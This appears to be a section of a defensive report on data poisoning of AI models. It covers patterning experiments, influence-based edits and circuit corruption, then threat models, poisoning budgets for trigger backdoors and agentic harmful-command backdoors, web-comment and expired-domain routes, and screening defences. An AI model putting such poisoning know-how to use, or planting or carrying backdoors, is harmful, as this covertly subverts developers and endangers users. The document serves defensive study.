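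The first dataset also had a stronger effect than the second. It replaced about 18% of the training strings and eliminated the correct rule, while the second replaced roughly twice as many and left the models split between the two rules. Wang and Murfet's explanation is that adding a rare type of string has more effect than adding more of a common one. Of 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. Another possible reason is that the first dataset pushed models towards the rule that most of them already learned. If that matters, an attacker who wants a crude shortcut has an easier job than a defender who wants the intended rule and can use only data on which the rules agree. However, the defender can usually do better by adding examples on which the rules disagree.

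### What the data installed

Both experiments steered structures that can also form when a model trains on the original data. The induction circuit forms under ordinary training, and each bracket rule occurs in some models trained on the original strings.

The closest result to a new structure comes from two supporting experiments in which Wang and Murfet chose the data by hand. They used a map that places tokens close together if the model's heads respond to them similarly. The original language model's map has a protrusion, the "spacing fin", in which spaces and line breaks are ordered by how many similar characters come just before them. When Wang and Murfet collapsed long runs of spaces in the training text and retrained the model, the fin lost its shape.

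They then guessed that long runs of some other character would produce a similar fin. They replaced many of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of brackets of random length, and a model trained on the altered text developed a new "delimiter fin", ordered by the number of preceding brackets. This model's loss on the original text was almost the same as the original model's throughout training. That is somewhat worrying for a defender, because a change in internal organisation needn't show up in average performance.

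This result is still weak evidence that someone could calculate the data needed to create a wholly new mechanism. Wang and Murfet had an existing fin to copy, and they reasoned by analogy instead of solving the patterning equation. The fin is a pattern in the model's responses to data, and they did not work out what computation produces it or show that it affects anything beyond the handling of repeated brackets. An attacker who wanted, say, a circuit that recognised one company's name and changed the model's advice would need to do much more than this.

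### Correcting a bias in reward models

*Patterning in Practice*, published by Wang and colleagues in September 2026, provides the evidence that patterning works in larger models. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model, on about 74,500 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The model learned to favour long and heavily formatted answers.

They measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that writes each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style. The original reward model chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. It chose correctly in 21.4% of the Hard mathematics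 comparisons.

They aimed to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. They calculated a weight for every training pair, then retrained the model with five random seeds. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6%, and accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0 points. Average accuracy across RM-Bench hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, the model's score fell by 1.4 points.

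The average combines very different results across subjects. Hard accuracy in open-ended chat more than doubled, from 29.9% to 65.9%, while in programming it stayed at about 29%. The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

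Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The calculation had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, apparently because they looked like examples of a preference for length. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two-thirds of the damage and kept the improvement on Hard comparisons. A more detailed target, with separate losses for each subject, almost entirely avoided the problem, but it improved Hard accuracy by less (10.2 points) and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

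An attacker would face the same difficulty. A target that captures only part of what they want can cause conspicuous damage elsewhere, and they may not be able to check for this by retraining the victim's model.

The weights correlated only weakly with the difference in word count between the two answers (r = −0.23), so they did more than penalise length. When Wang and colleagues tried weights based on length alone, the model overcorrected until it did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by much more than with the original weights. The induction experiment lacked this kind of comparison, and the result here suggests that the measurements contain information that an obvious rule of thumb would miss.

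They also tested whether weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model would work on other models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the simpler target.

| Retrained model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

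Transfer within the Gemma family was almost complete. In Llama, which comes from a different developer, the improvement on Hard comparisons was less than twice its standard error and might be noise. An attacker calculating poison on one model to use against another would therefore do much better with a close relative of the target.

This work provides limited evidence about planting mechanisms because its targets were losses on a benchmark, so it counts as steering outputs. The reward model may have stopped using length as a cue, or it may have kept the cue and learned something that offsets it. Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

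Second, the intervention changed labels as well as weights. Where the equation gave a pair a negative weight, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels, so the answer marked as worse was now marked as better. They did this to roughly 4,000 pairs for the simpler target and 13,500 for the detailed one. Many of the swapped labels are presumably wrong, and a reviewer who read the pairs could notice. An attacker who wanted every label to be correct would have to give up the swaps, and the main results don't separate their effect from that of the reweighting.

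Third, Wang and colleagues took their target from RM-Bench and also used it as their main measure of success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The improvement is large enough that it probably isn't an artefact of these choices, but its size may differ on a fresh test.

### Editing the examples instead

An attacker usually has more control over what a document contains than over how much weight it gets, so Rosser and colleagues calculated how to change the content. Their main experiments used a small image classifier. For each of 200 test images and each of the ten labels, they found the 100 training images with the most useful influence on that label and altered them slightly. They then repeated the last of ten passes through the training data with the altered images.

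Across these 2,000 experiments, the probability of the chosen label rose by 23 percentage points on average. The chosen label was the top answer in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% afterwards. The starting figure was 10% because one of the ten labels had to be the top answer for every image. In the 1,800 experiments where the chosen label was not already the top answer, the attack made it the top answer 547 times (about 30%).

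Random noise of the same size did almost nothing, so the direction of the edits matters. The edits also worked much better than replacing the single most influential training image with a mislabelled copy of the test image. Replacing all 100 images with mislabelled copies worked better still, although the subtle edits came close in some experiments. An attacker who uses subtle edits instead of mislabelled copies is therefore harder to notice but loses some influence over the model.

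Results were weaker when the attacker and the victim used different types of network. Rosser and colleagues calculated edits on one architecture and trained another on the edited data, then repeated the test with the two architectures swapped. Some label combinations transferred well, with increases of 20 to 50 percentage points, but many did not. These figures are the best results for each combination, so a typical attempt would do worse.

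The attack also generally became less effective when Rosser and colleagues retrained for more than one pass, up to a full run from scratch. One would expect this, because the method calculates its edits around a particular set of nearly finished parameters. In Wang and Murfet's experiments, by contrast, the modified data shaped the whole run from the start. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that their current attacks would survive full pretraining or later post-training.

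In language models, the method could alter probabilities but rarely changed an answer. In one experiment, Rosser and colleagues used a small transformer trained on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They tried to make the model apply the wrong shift. In an example with a 29-letter alphabet, their target shift gained more probability than any other, but the model remained confident in the correct one.

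With a 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better for shifts that share a factor with 26. Transformers often solve this kind of arithmetic by representing numbers as positions on circles, and Rosser and colleagues suggest that the edits act on those existing representations. If so, the mechanism already in the model partly determines which attacks can succeed. The setting was unrealistic in that they altered the model's internal representation of each token instead of the text itself.

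In a final set of experiments, they edited actual text to make a model predict one animal where it would normally predict another. The model had 8 million parameters and was trained on children's stories. They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last stretch of training, changing about a tenth of the tokens in each. The probability of the chosen animal rose more than that of the others, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. The edits were also less subtle than those to images. Their published example reads as garbled English, with words that don't fit their sentences.

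### Why reweighting sometimes fails

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared the two kinds of intervention on the same examples. They fine-tuned four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and used influence functions to find the training examples that most increased or decreased the model's tendency to admit that a question had no answer. They then intervened on 2.5% of the data in each case.

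Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects. Sometimes the behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the prediction, and changing the strength of the intervention didn't produce a consistent trend. But keeping the questions and rewriting the answers reliably moved the behaviour in whichever direction the researchers chose. The largest model originally declined 47% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples that supposedly encouraged declining raised the rate to 60%, and rewriting those that supposedly discouraged it raised the rate to 63%. Rewriting the same number of random examples raised it to 50%.

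They found a similar contrast when they tried to weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. Its score on HarmBench, a benchmark of such requests, began at 0.84. Doubling or deleting examples left it between 0.81 and 0.86. Rewriting random examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.63, and rewriting influential ones lowered it to as little as 0.42. On another benchmark, rewriting random examples did about as much damage as rewriting influential ones. Most of the effect seems to come from the content of the new answers, though choosing which examples to rewrite often adds to it.

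This suggests that steering a model by adjusting a small number of correct examples would be difficult. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting answers was effective, but rewritten answers openly demonstrate the desired behaviour, so this is ordinary output-targeted poisoning with better-chosen locations.

It doesn't contradict the patterning results, though, since the interventions differ in several ways. Patterning gave almost every example in the reward-model dataset a new weight, whereas Luo and colleagues reweighted one example in forty. Wang and Murfet silenced or amplified a whole category of tokens for an entire training run. Wang and colleagues swapped labels, which is closer to rewriting the data than to reweighting it. Patterning also uses susceptibilities, whereas Luo and colleagues used classical influence functions, which may predict less well in large networks. No published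 experiment varies these factors one at a time. The simplest reading is that reweighting works when it covers much of the data, which would make it more useful to a developer than to an outsider.

### Damaging a known circuit

Another way to choose data is to study a circuit first and then design examples that should interfere with one of its parts. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*. They used a task that earlier researchers had analysed in detail, in which the model should continue "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca".

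The circuit first detects that "Mark" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads then make later heads, called name movers, attend less to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three corrupted datasets of 6,360 sentences each. In the first, each sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier in it. In the second, each sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". These two datasets damaged the circuit in different ways.

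| Heads | Normal function | After training on random names | After training on the repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | Steer name movers away from the repeated name | Steer them away from both names | Have almost no effect |
| Name movers | Copy the other name | Lose the ability to copy it | Promote the repeated name and suppress the other |
| Negative name movers | Suppress the other name | Function weakens | Suppress the repeated name |

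In both cases, most of the change occurred inside the existing circuit. The model mainly lost or redirected functions it already had, although a few additional heads took on copies of the altered functions.

After three passes through the dataset of random names, the model could still give the right answer even though its name movers had stopped working properly. In one example, the correct name was still the top answer, but it was only about 1.35 times as probable as the next candidate, a name that appeared nowhere in the sentence. The model would have passed a test that recorded only the top answer. With further training, the remaining preference for the correct name disappeared. The repeated-name dataset had a quicker and more obvious effect. On average, the correct name's raw score fell from 3.55 above the repeated name's to 11.06 below it after five passes.

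The third dataset replaced the second "Mark" with a random name, which should have disrupted the heads that detect repetition, but it produced no statistically significant change in the model's mechanisms. Chhabra and colleagues knew the circuit in advance and still couldn't reliably predict from its diagram which data would damage it. An attacker therefore has reason to want a method like patterning, which measures the data's effect instead of guessing it.

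They then fine-tuned the damaged models on the correct sentences. The original functions returned within a few passes, and in the models they analysed, the recovered mechanism was stronger than before the corruption. They found similar damage and recovery in a second circuit, which completes phrases such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

The recovery is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the defender. Chhabra and colleagues knew which task the attack had damaged and had thousands of correct examples of it. GPT-2 small had also learned the correct circuit before the corruption began, and the brief fine-tuning may have left much of it in place. If an attacker influenced pretraining from the start, there might be no correct circuit for clean data to restore.

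## Estimating what an attack would require: access, knowledge, data and computing power

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers owned the model, the data and the training code, but an attacker usually has much less. To judge the danger to a particular training run, a defender has to work out which data an attacker could reach, what they would need to know, and how much data and computing power they would need.

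### Writing a threat model

A threat model is a written description of the attack a defender is preparing for. It covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and the data they can add, edit or delete. It should also define what counts as a successful attack, because published estimates of what an attack requires depend heavily on that definition.

As a simple first case, suppose the fraudster in the invoice example owns one of the registered suppliers, and the company trains its classifier on the 40,000 invoices it received last year.

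| Question | Answer for the fraudster |
|---|---|
| What do they want? | A classifier that follows the order-number rule |
| Which data can they reach? | They can add up to 300 genuine invoices a year. They can't change labels or delete other suppliers' invoices |
| What do they know? | The format of the invoices, but not the model or the rest of the data |
| What can they spend? | A few months and an ordinary computer |
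| What counts as success? | The company pays a false invoice from an unregistered supplier |

The two attacks described earlier require different data. The output-targeted attack needs false "approve" labels, so the fraudster would need an accomplice on the company's staff. The mechanism-targeted attack needs only genuine invoices, which any supplier can send.

A developer of large models has more attackers to consider. *AI Integrity* ranks nation-states as the most likely, because they have strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotaging other technologies. It rates insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, but says terrorists would probably manage only crude attacks on public data. It gives criminals low priority because ransomware and theft pay better. This ranking is a judgement about frontier developers and doesn't suit the invoice company, whose attacker is an ordinary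 criminal.

### What each route allows

The public web is the easiest place to plant poisoned data. Anyone can publish a page, post a comment or upload code, though they can't make a developer collect it. *AI Integrity* describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to get past the model's safety guardrails.

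Wikipedia also lets outsiders edit text that developers are very likely to use. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. The second figure depends on how much of the dataset comes from Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, so the same attack would affect roughly 0.004% of them.

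Some shared datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the text separately. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and choose what later users download from them. This attacker can replace or remove existing content, which someone who only posts comments cannot do.

Post-training data is smaller and mostly private. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get it from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route less. An employee with access to the data is in a stronger position. According to *AI Integrity*, the employee could read the filtering code and write poison that passes it, and developers may check this data less carefully than web text because they trust its source. Attackers have another opening when developers fine-tune agents on recordings of other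 agents using live websites, because a hostile page can influence what the recorded agent does.

An attacker who supplies the model itself doesn't need to control any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a hidden malicious behaviour. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both make coding agents run an attacker's code. Changing the parameters directly is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but a threat model should still include it if training starts from a downloaded checkpoint. Otherwise the defender may screen every document and still miss a backdoor that was already in the checkpoint.

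| Route | Can add | Can edit | Can delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Pages, comments and code | Their own pages and open wikis | Their own pages |
| Datasets made of web addresses | Nothing beyond the list | Content at addresses they buy | Content at addresses they buy |
| Contract work | Examples and labels | Items assigned to them | Items they can reject |
| User feedback | Conversations and ratings | Nothing | Nothing |
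| Inside access to post-training data | Anything | Anything | Anything |
| Downloaded checkpoint | Needs no data | Needs no data | Needs no data |

### From a web page to a training set

Publishing poison doesn't guarantee that a model will train on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds for comments on other people's websites by multiplying three probabilities:

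1. The page has a comment section. The researchers found one on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.
2. The comment survives when software extracts plain text from the page. This happened in 71.9% of simulated cases.
3. The page passes the developer's filters. Only 5.5% did, after rules about length and repetition, a check that the text is in English, and a quality score.

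The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They also examined advertisements, but this route failed because the advert's text doesn't appear in the extracted page.

The figure of 190,000 includes pages without a comment section. An attacker who skipped those would have to post only about 6,000 comments. But the calculation assumes that every comment section accepts automated posts, and it starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected. For ethical reasons, the researchers inserted comments into stored copies of pages rather than live sites, so they couldn't measure how many sites would block the comments. They also tested only one set of filters.

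A larger uncertainty is whether 250 comments would be enough. That target comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments.

### What the attacker needs to know

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its data or how the developer will post-train it. They assume only that the poisoned documents enter pretraining at random positions. They poisoned the pretraining data of models that they later trained to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, aiming to make the finished agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger.

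Attacks that calculate their poison require more knowledge. Rosser and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to a similar model, called a proxy, and a representative sample of the training data. Patterning would need at least as much, plus a model in which the target structure already exists. Keeping the architecture and data secret is therefore a weak defence against Hu and colleagues' attack but a better one against calculated attacks. Secrecy helps less when the developer's model closely resembles an open-weight one, since the example weights in *Patterning in Practice* transferred well within a model family.

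Public information about training data also helps an attacker get poison through the filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that projects such as Olmo and FineWeb publish their data sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can test text against the same filters in advance. It also suggests that attacks may be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of documents makes up a larger share of the data. A cautious defender should assume that the attacker has read everything the developer has published.

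Some experiments give the attacker an advantage that their threat model rules out. The attacker in *Infusion* can't control the order of the training data, yet Rosser and colleagues introduced the edited images only in the last of ten passes. If someone altered the dataset before training began, the edits would be present in all ten passes. The attack was generally weaker under that condition.

### How much data the published attacks used

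Early estimates expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the dataset. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. Rosser and colleagues cite the same work as showing that attacks can succeed at rates as low as 0.001%. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. If the required share stayed fixed, an attacker would need more poisoned data for a larger dataset. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens.

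Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly between 50 tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

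The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

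The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were in the same batch, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Scattering the poison thinly across the web would avoid this problem.

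The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack goal. Hu and colleagues pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from about 500,000 poisoned documents. After clean post-training, the attack on the model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts. However, they ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of producing the command, about 90% of prompts would count as successes under this rule.

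The actual rate per attempt was 50.9%, so this was still a strong attack. For a defender, the rate over 32 attempts is appropriate if an attacker can trigger the agent repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, but the rate per attempt is a better guide if the attacker has a single opportunity.

The attack was much weaker at the lowest successful budget. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the harmful command appeared at least once for 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of all attempts (about 22 of 32,000). This run also used a different trigger, an unusual string that the attacker has to insert, whereas the 92.7% figure is for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. The comparable run with the inserted trigger at 0.1% of the data succeeded at least once for 20.0% of prompts, so a budget 200 times smaller reduced the success rate by a factor of about 14.

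All five runs with 250 documents scored zero. This doesn't contradict the gibberish result, because Hu and colleagues wanted a specific working command and measured it after post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues' documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so their run with 2,500 documents used only slightly more poisoned tokens than the 250 documents that produced gibberish.

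*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an attack with a different goal, making a model favour one company over a rival without any trigger. Poison making up 0.001% of the tokens clearly affected a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters, but most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning. The table compares these budgets with those from *Infusion* and the bracket task.

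| Goal and model | Budget | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, 600M to 13B parameters | 250 documents (0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens) | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | Succeeded at every size |
| The same | 100 documents | The same | Failed |
| Harmful command after a naturally occurring trigger, 4B | About 500,000 documents (0.1%) | Command appears in at least 1 of 32 attempts | 92.7% of prompts |
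| The same | The same | Command appears in a single attempt | 50.9% of attempts |
| Harmful command after an inserted trigger, 4B | 2,500 documents (0.0005%) | Command appears in at least 1 of 32 attempts | 1.4% of prompts |
| Harmful command after either trigger, 0.6B to 4B | 250 documents | The same | 0% in all five runs |
| Preference for one company, 1.3B before fine-tuning | 0.001% of tokens | Text favouring that company gets the higher probability | 63.7%, against 52.5% for a clean model |
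| Wrong label for an image, small classifier | 100 of 45,000 images edited (0.22%) | Chosen label becomes the top answer | 37%, up from 10% |
| Cruder bracket rule, small transformer | 36,600 of 200,000 strings replaced (18.3%) | Model follows the cruder rule on an out-of-distribution test | All 100 models |

Results also vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. In three runs at 0.1%, the model with 1.7 billion parameters scored between 24.4% and 83.5% for the naturally occurring trigger. Hu and colleagues used only one seed for each smaller budget, and the run with 2,500 documents did better than the one with 50,000, which they attribute to noise. A defender shouldn't treat 2,500 documents as a threshold, or take a single score of zero as proof of safety.

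The design of the poison can matter more than the amount. When Hu and colleagues kept the poisoning budget at 0.1% but wrote the poisoned documents differently, the success rate for the naturally occurring trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. A published budget therefore applies only to the attack tested, and a better-designed attack could need less poison.

### What a mechanism-targeted attack might need

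The bracket task gives the closest estimate of how much data a mechanism-targeted attack would need. To make models learn the cruder rule, Wang and Murfet generated 18,300 "almost nested" strings, used each twice, and removed 36,600 ordinary incorrect strings to make room. An outsider who could only add strings would need about 44,800 to reach the same 18.3% share of the dataset. For their other dataset, they report removing 67,100 strings and adding 76,000. These figures don't quite match, but the share was somewhere between 34% and 38%.

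These shares are far larger than any in the backdoor experiments. However, Wang and Murfet were testing whether the method worked at all, and they didn't look for the smallest dataset that would do it. All 100 models learned the cruder rule, so far fewer added strings might have been enough. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, tested both 100 and 250 documents, which placed their threshold between the two.

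It isn't clear how the bracket result scales to a large language model. If an attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, an attacker would need to supply 18.3% of a 260-billion-token dataset, or about 48 billion tokens, which no outsider could plausibly do. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, 36,600 strings of at most 40 brackets would be enough, which is less than 1.5 million tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30,000, and no experiment has tested either for a mechanism-targeted attack.

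There are other reasons not to compare toy experiments directly with pretraining. The bracket models trained on each string five times, whereas a model in pretraining may see most documents only once. The bracket dataset also excluded, by design, every string that would distinguish the two rules. A web-scale dataset probably contains some examples that count against the attacker's preferred mechanism, and the poison would have to outweigh them. But the web contains far more patterns than a defender could check, so some gaps will remain.

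In *Infusion*, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 30,000 ciphers, which is 0.33%, although the paper gives the share as 0.03%. They also edited 100 children's stories, which made up 0.16% of the 64,000 stories in the last stretch of training but only 0.005% of the full dataset. The larger percentage describes the attack better because the model was nearly finished when training reached the edited stories. Using the share of the full dataset would make the attack look easier than it was.

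An outsider could not carry out the induction experiment, because only the person running the training can change how much each token counts towards the loss. An outsider could strengthen the circuit by publishing more text with repeated pairs. To weaken it, they would have to dilute the repetition with other text, and halving its share would mean doubling the size of the dataset. Suppressing a common structure from outside is therefore much less practical than encouraging one.

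### Why the smallest shift doesn't use the fewest documents

The patterning equation gives the data shift with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), but that shift can require a much larger budget than the attacker needs. Suppose four documents each have a response of 1, meaning that raising a document's weight by 1 moves the internal measurement by 1, and the attacker wants to move the measurement by 1.

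| | Changes to the four documents | Norm | Documents touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with the smallest norm | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Solution with the fewest documents | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both solutions have the intended effect, at least to first order. Squaring penalises large changes heavily, so the equation spreads the adjustment over as many documents as possible. With 10,000 such documents, it would change each by 0.0001. That suits a developer, who can adjust every weight and wants to disturb the data as little as possible. An attacker who controls only a few documents needs to make large changes to those few.

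For a threat model, a defender should estimate the fewest documents that could produce the target change. Dividing that change by the largest effect one document could have gives a rough lower bound. If the target is 1 and no document can contribute more than 0.002, the attacker needs at least 500 documents. The true number will be higher if only a few documents have such a large effect. The estimate also assumes that the documents' effects add linearly, which may not hold when the attacker concentrates the whole change on a few examples.

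The equation also assumes that weights can go down as well as up. Suppose one document has a response of 1, another has a response of −1, and the target is a total change of 1. The solution with the smallest norm raises the first document's weight by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.5. Someone who can only add data has to get the whole effect from the first document, so they need to raise its weight by twice as much. Lowering a weight means deleting some copies of a document or making it count for less. Deletion can't take a weight below zero, which would train the model away from the example. A defender who bases an estimate of an attacker's budget on a patterning experiment should check how much of the shift was negative, because most outsiders couldn't carry out that part.

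### Computing power

The attack of Hu and colleagues requires little computing power once someone has found a design that works. They used a commercial language model to write their poisoned documents and made no calculations on the victim's model. Rehearsing the attack takes more computing power. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 16 high-end processors four and a half days, or about 1,700 processor-hours, and post-training added roughly another 100. Because results vary so much between seeds, a careful attacker would want to repeat the rehearsal several times.

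Patterning takes much more computing power relative to the size of the model. Wang and Murfet measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on one sample of text. They count the step that calculates gradients as three forward passes. By this count, training their small language model took about 15 million forward passes. The measurements for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as the training run they wanted to influence.

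Most of this computation comes from repetition. The method took 1,200 draws for each of the 16 attention heads, or 19,200 in total, and each draw ran the model on all the text being measured. The total computation therefore implies about 400,000 samples of text. Measuring fewer examples takes much less computation. In the bracket task, 1,024 strings and 20,000 draws per model come to about 20 million forward passes, or roughly seven times the computation needed to train one of those models. Wang and Murfet then identified the useful types of string by eye and generated more of them without further measurement.

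They expect measurement to need less computing power relative to training as models grow. When developers increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, the computing power needed for training rises with the square of model size. The computing power needed to measure a fixed set of components on a fixed set of examples rises only in proportion to size. A model 1,000 times larger would need a million times as much computing power for training but only 1,000 times as much for measurement, so the ratio of measurement to training would fall from 500 to 0.5.

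This is probably too optimistic, because neither set is likely to stay fixed. Larger models have more components, although Wang and Murfet argue that the number grows slowly and report similar results after leaving out many heads. The number of examples is a bigger problem. If it had to grow in step with the training data, measurement would also need a million times more computing power, and the ratio would stay at 500. The savings in computing power depend on finding the right type of data from a sample, as in the bracket task, instead of measuring the whole dataset.

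Wang and Murfet suggest several ways to reduce the computing power required, such as training a second model to predict susceptibilities or intervening only during short periods when a structure is forming. They haven't yet shown that either works, and an outsider who publishes text months before training begins can't control when the model trains on it. But other researchers have measured the LLCs of models with billions of parameters, and *Patterning in Practice* applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion. The computing power required will probably exclude the invoice fraudster, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded state from attacking a model of moderate size.

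### Judging the invoice attack

The fraudster controls 300 of the invoice company's 40,000 invoices, or 0.75%. If the attack required the same share of the dataset as in the bracket experiment, they would need about 7,300 invoices, far more than one supplier could send. If it required a few hundred examples regardless of the dataset's size, they would have enough.

Published results can't show which of these is right, but the company can test it because retraining its classifier takes little computing power. It could add 300 simulated invoices with clear order numbers and barely legible supplier names, retrain the classifier with several random seeds, and check whether it starts to approve unregistered suppliers. If the attack fails at 300, the company should try larger numbers to see how many more invoices an attacker would need.

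The developer of a large language model can't repeat pretraining so freely, so it has to plan with less evidence. For a simple backdoor such as the gibberish attack, it should assume that a few hundred long documents are enough. For a mechanism-targeted attack, it should record the amount of poisoned data needed as unknown, because the 18.3% from the bracket task is not a minimum and no one has tested it at scale.

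## Screening training data before it is used

Stopping an attack costs least at the screening stage, before the expensive part of training begins. Screening works only if the poison leaves a trace that the check can find. Many attacks leave an obvious one, such as a strange trigger string or an answer that no honest contributor would write. Poisoned data is harder to catch when each example is genuine, correctly labelled and unremarkable, as with the fraudster's invoices.

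### Checking where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where each item of data came from and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), developers should also ask suppliers to certify their data, sign each trusted revision and check files against cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code.

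Hashes are a good defence against an attacker who buys expired domains. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues proposed that the people who compile a list of web addresses also publish a hash of the content at each one, so that anyone who later downloads different content can reject it. They wrote a patch that adds this check to the most popular download tool. An attacker might also edit a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. To counter this, the researchers suggested copying the pages in random order or holding back new edits until moderators have had time to reverse bad ones.

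These checks detect data that changed after someone trustworthy approved it. They miss data that was already bad when it was approved, which can include poison aimed at a model's internal mechanisms.

Provenance still helps because it lets a developer limit how much any one source contributes. If the invoice company used at most 50 invoices from each supplier, the fraudster could get only one-sixth as many invoices into the training data. On the web, an attacker can get around such a limit by posting on many sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests three responses: filter user comments separately from the rest of the page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flag pages whose comments have changed since the previous crawl. About 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without an account, so the second measure would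 affect many honest sites. The researchers did not test any of the three.

### Duplicates and suspicious text

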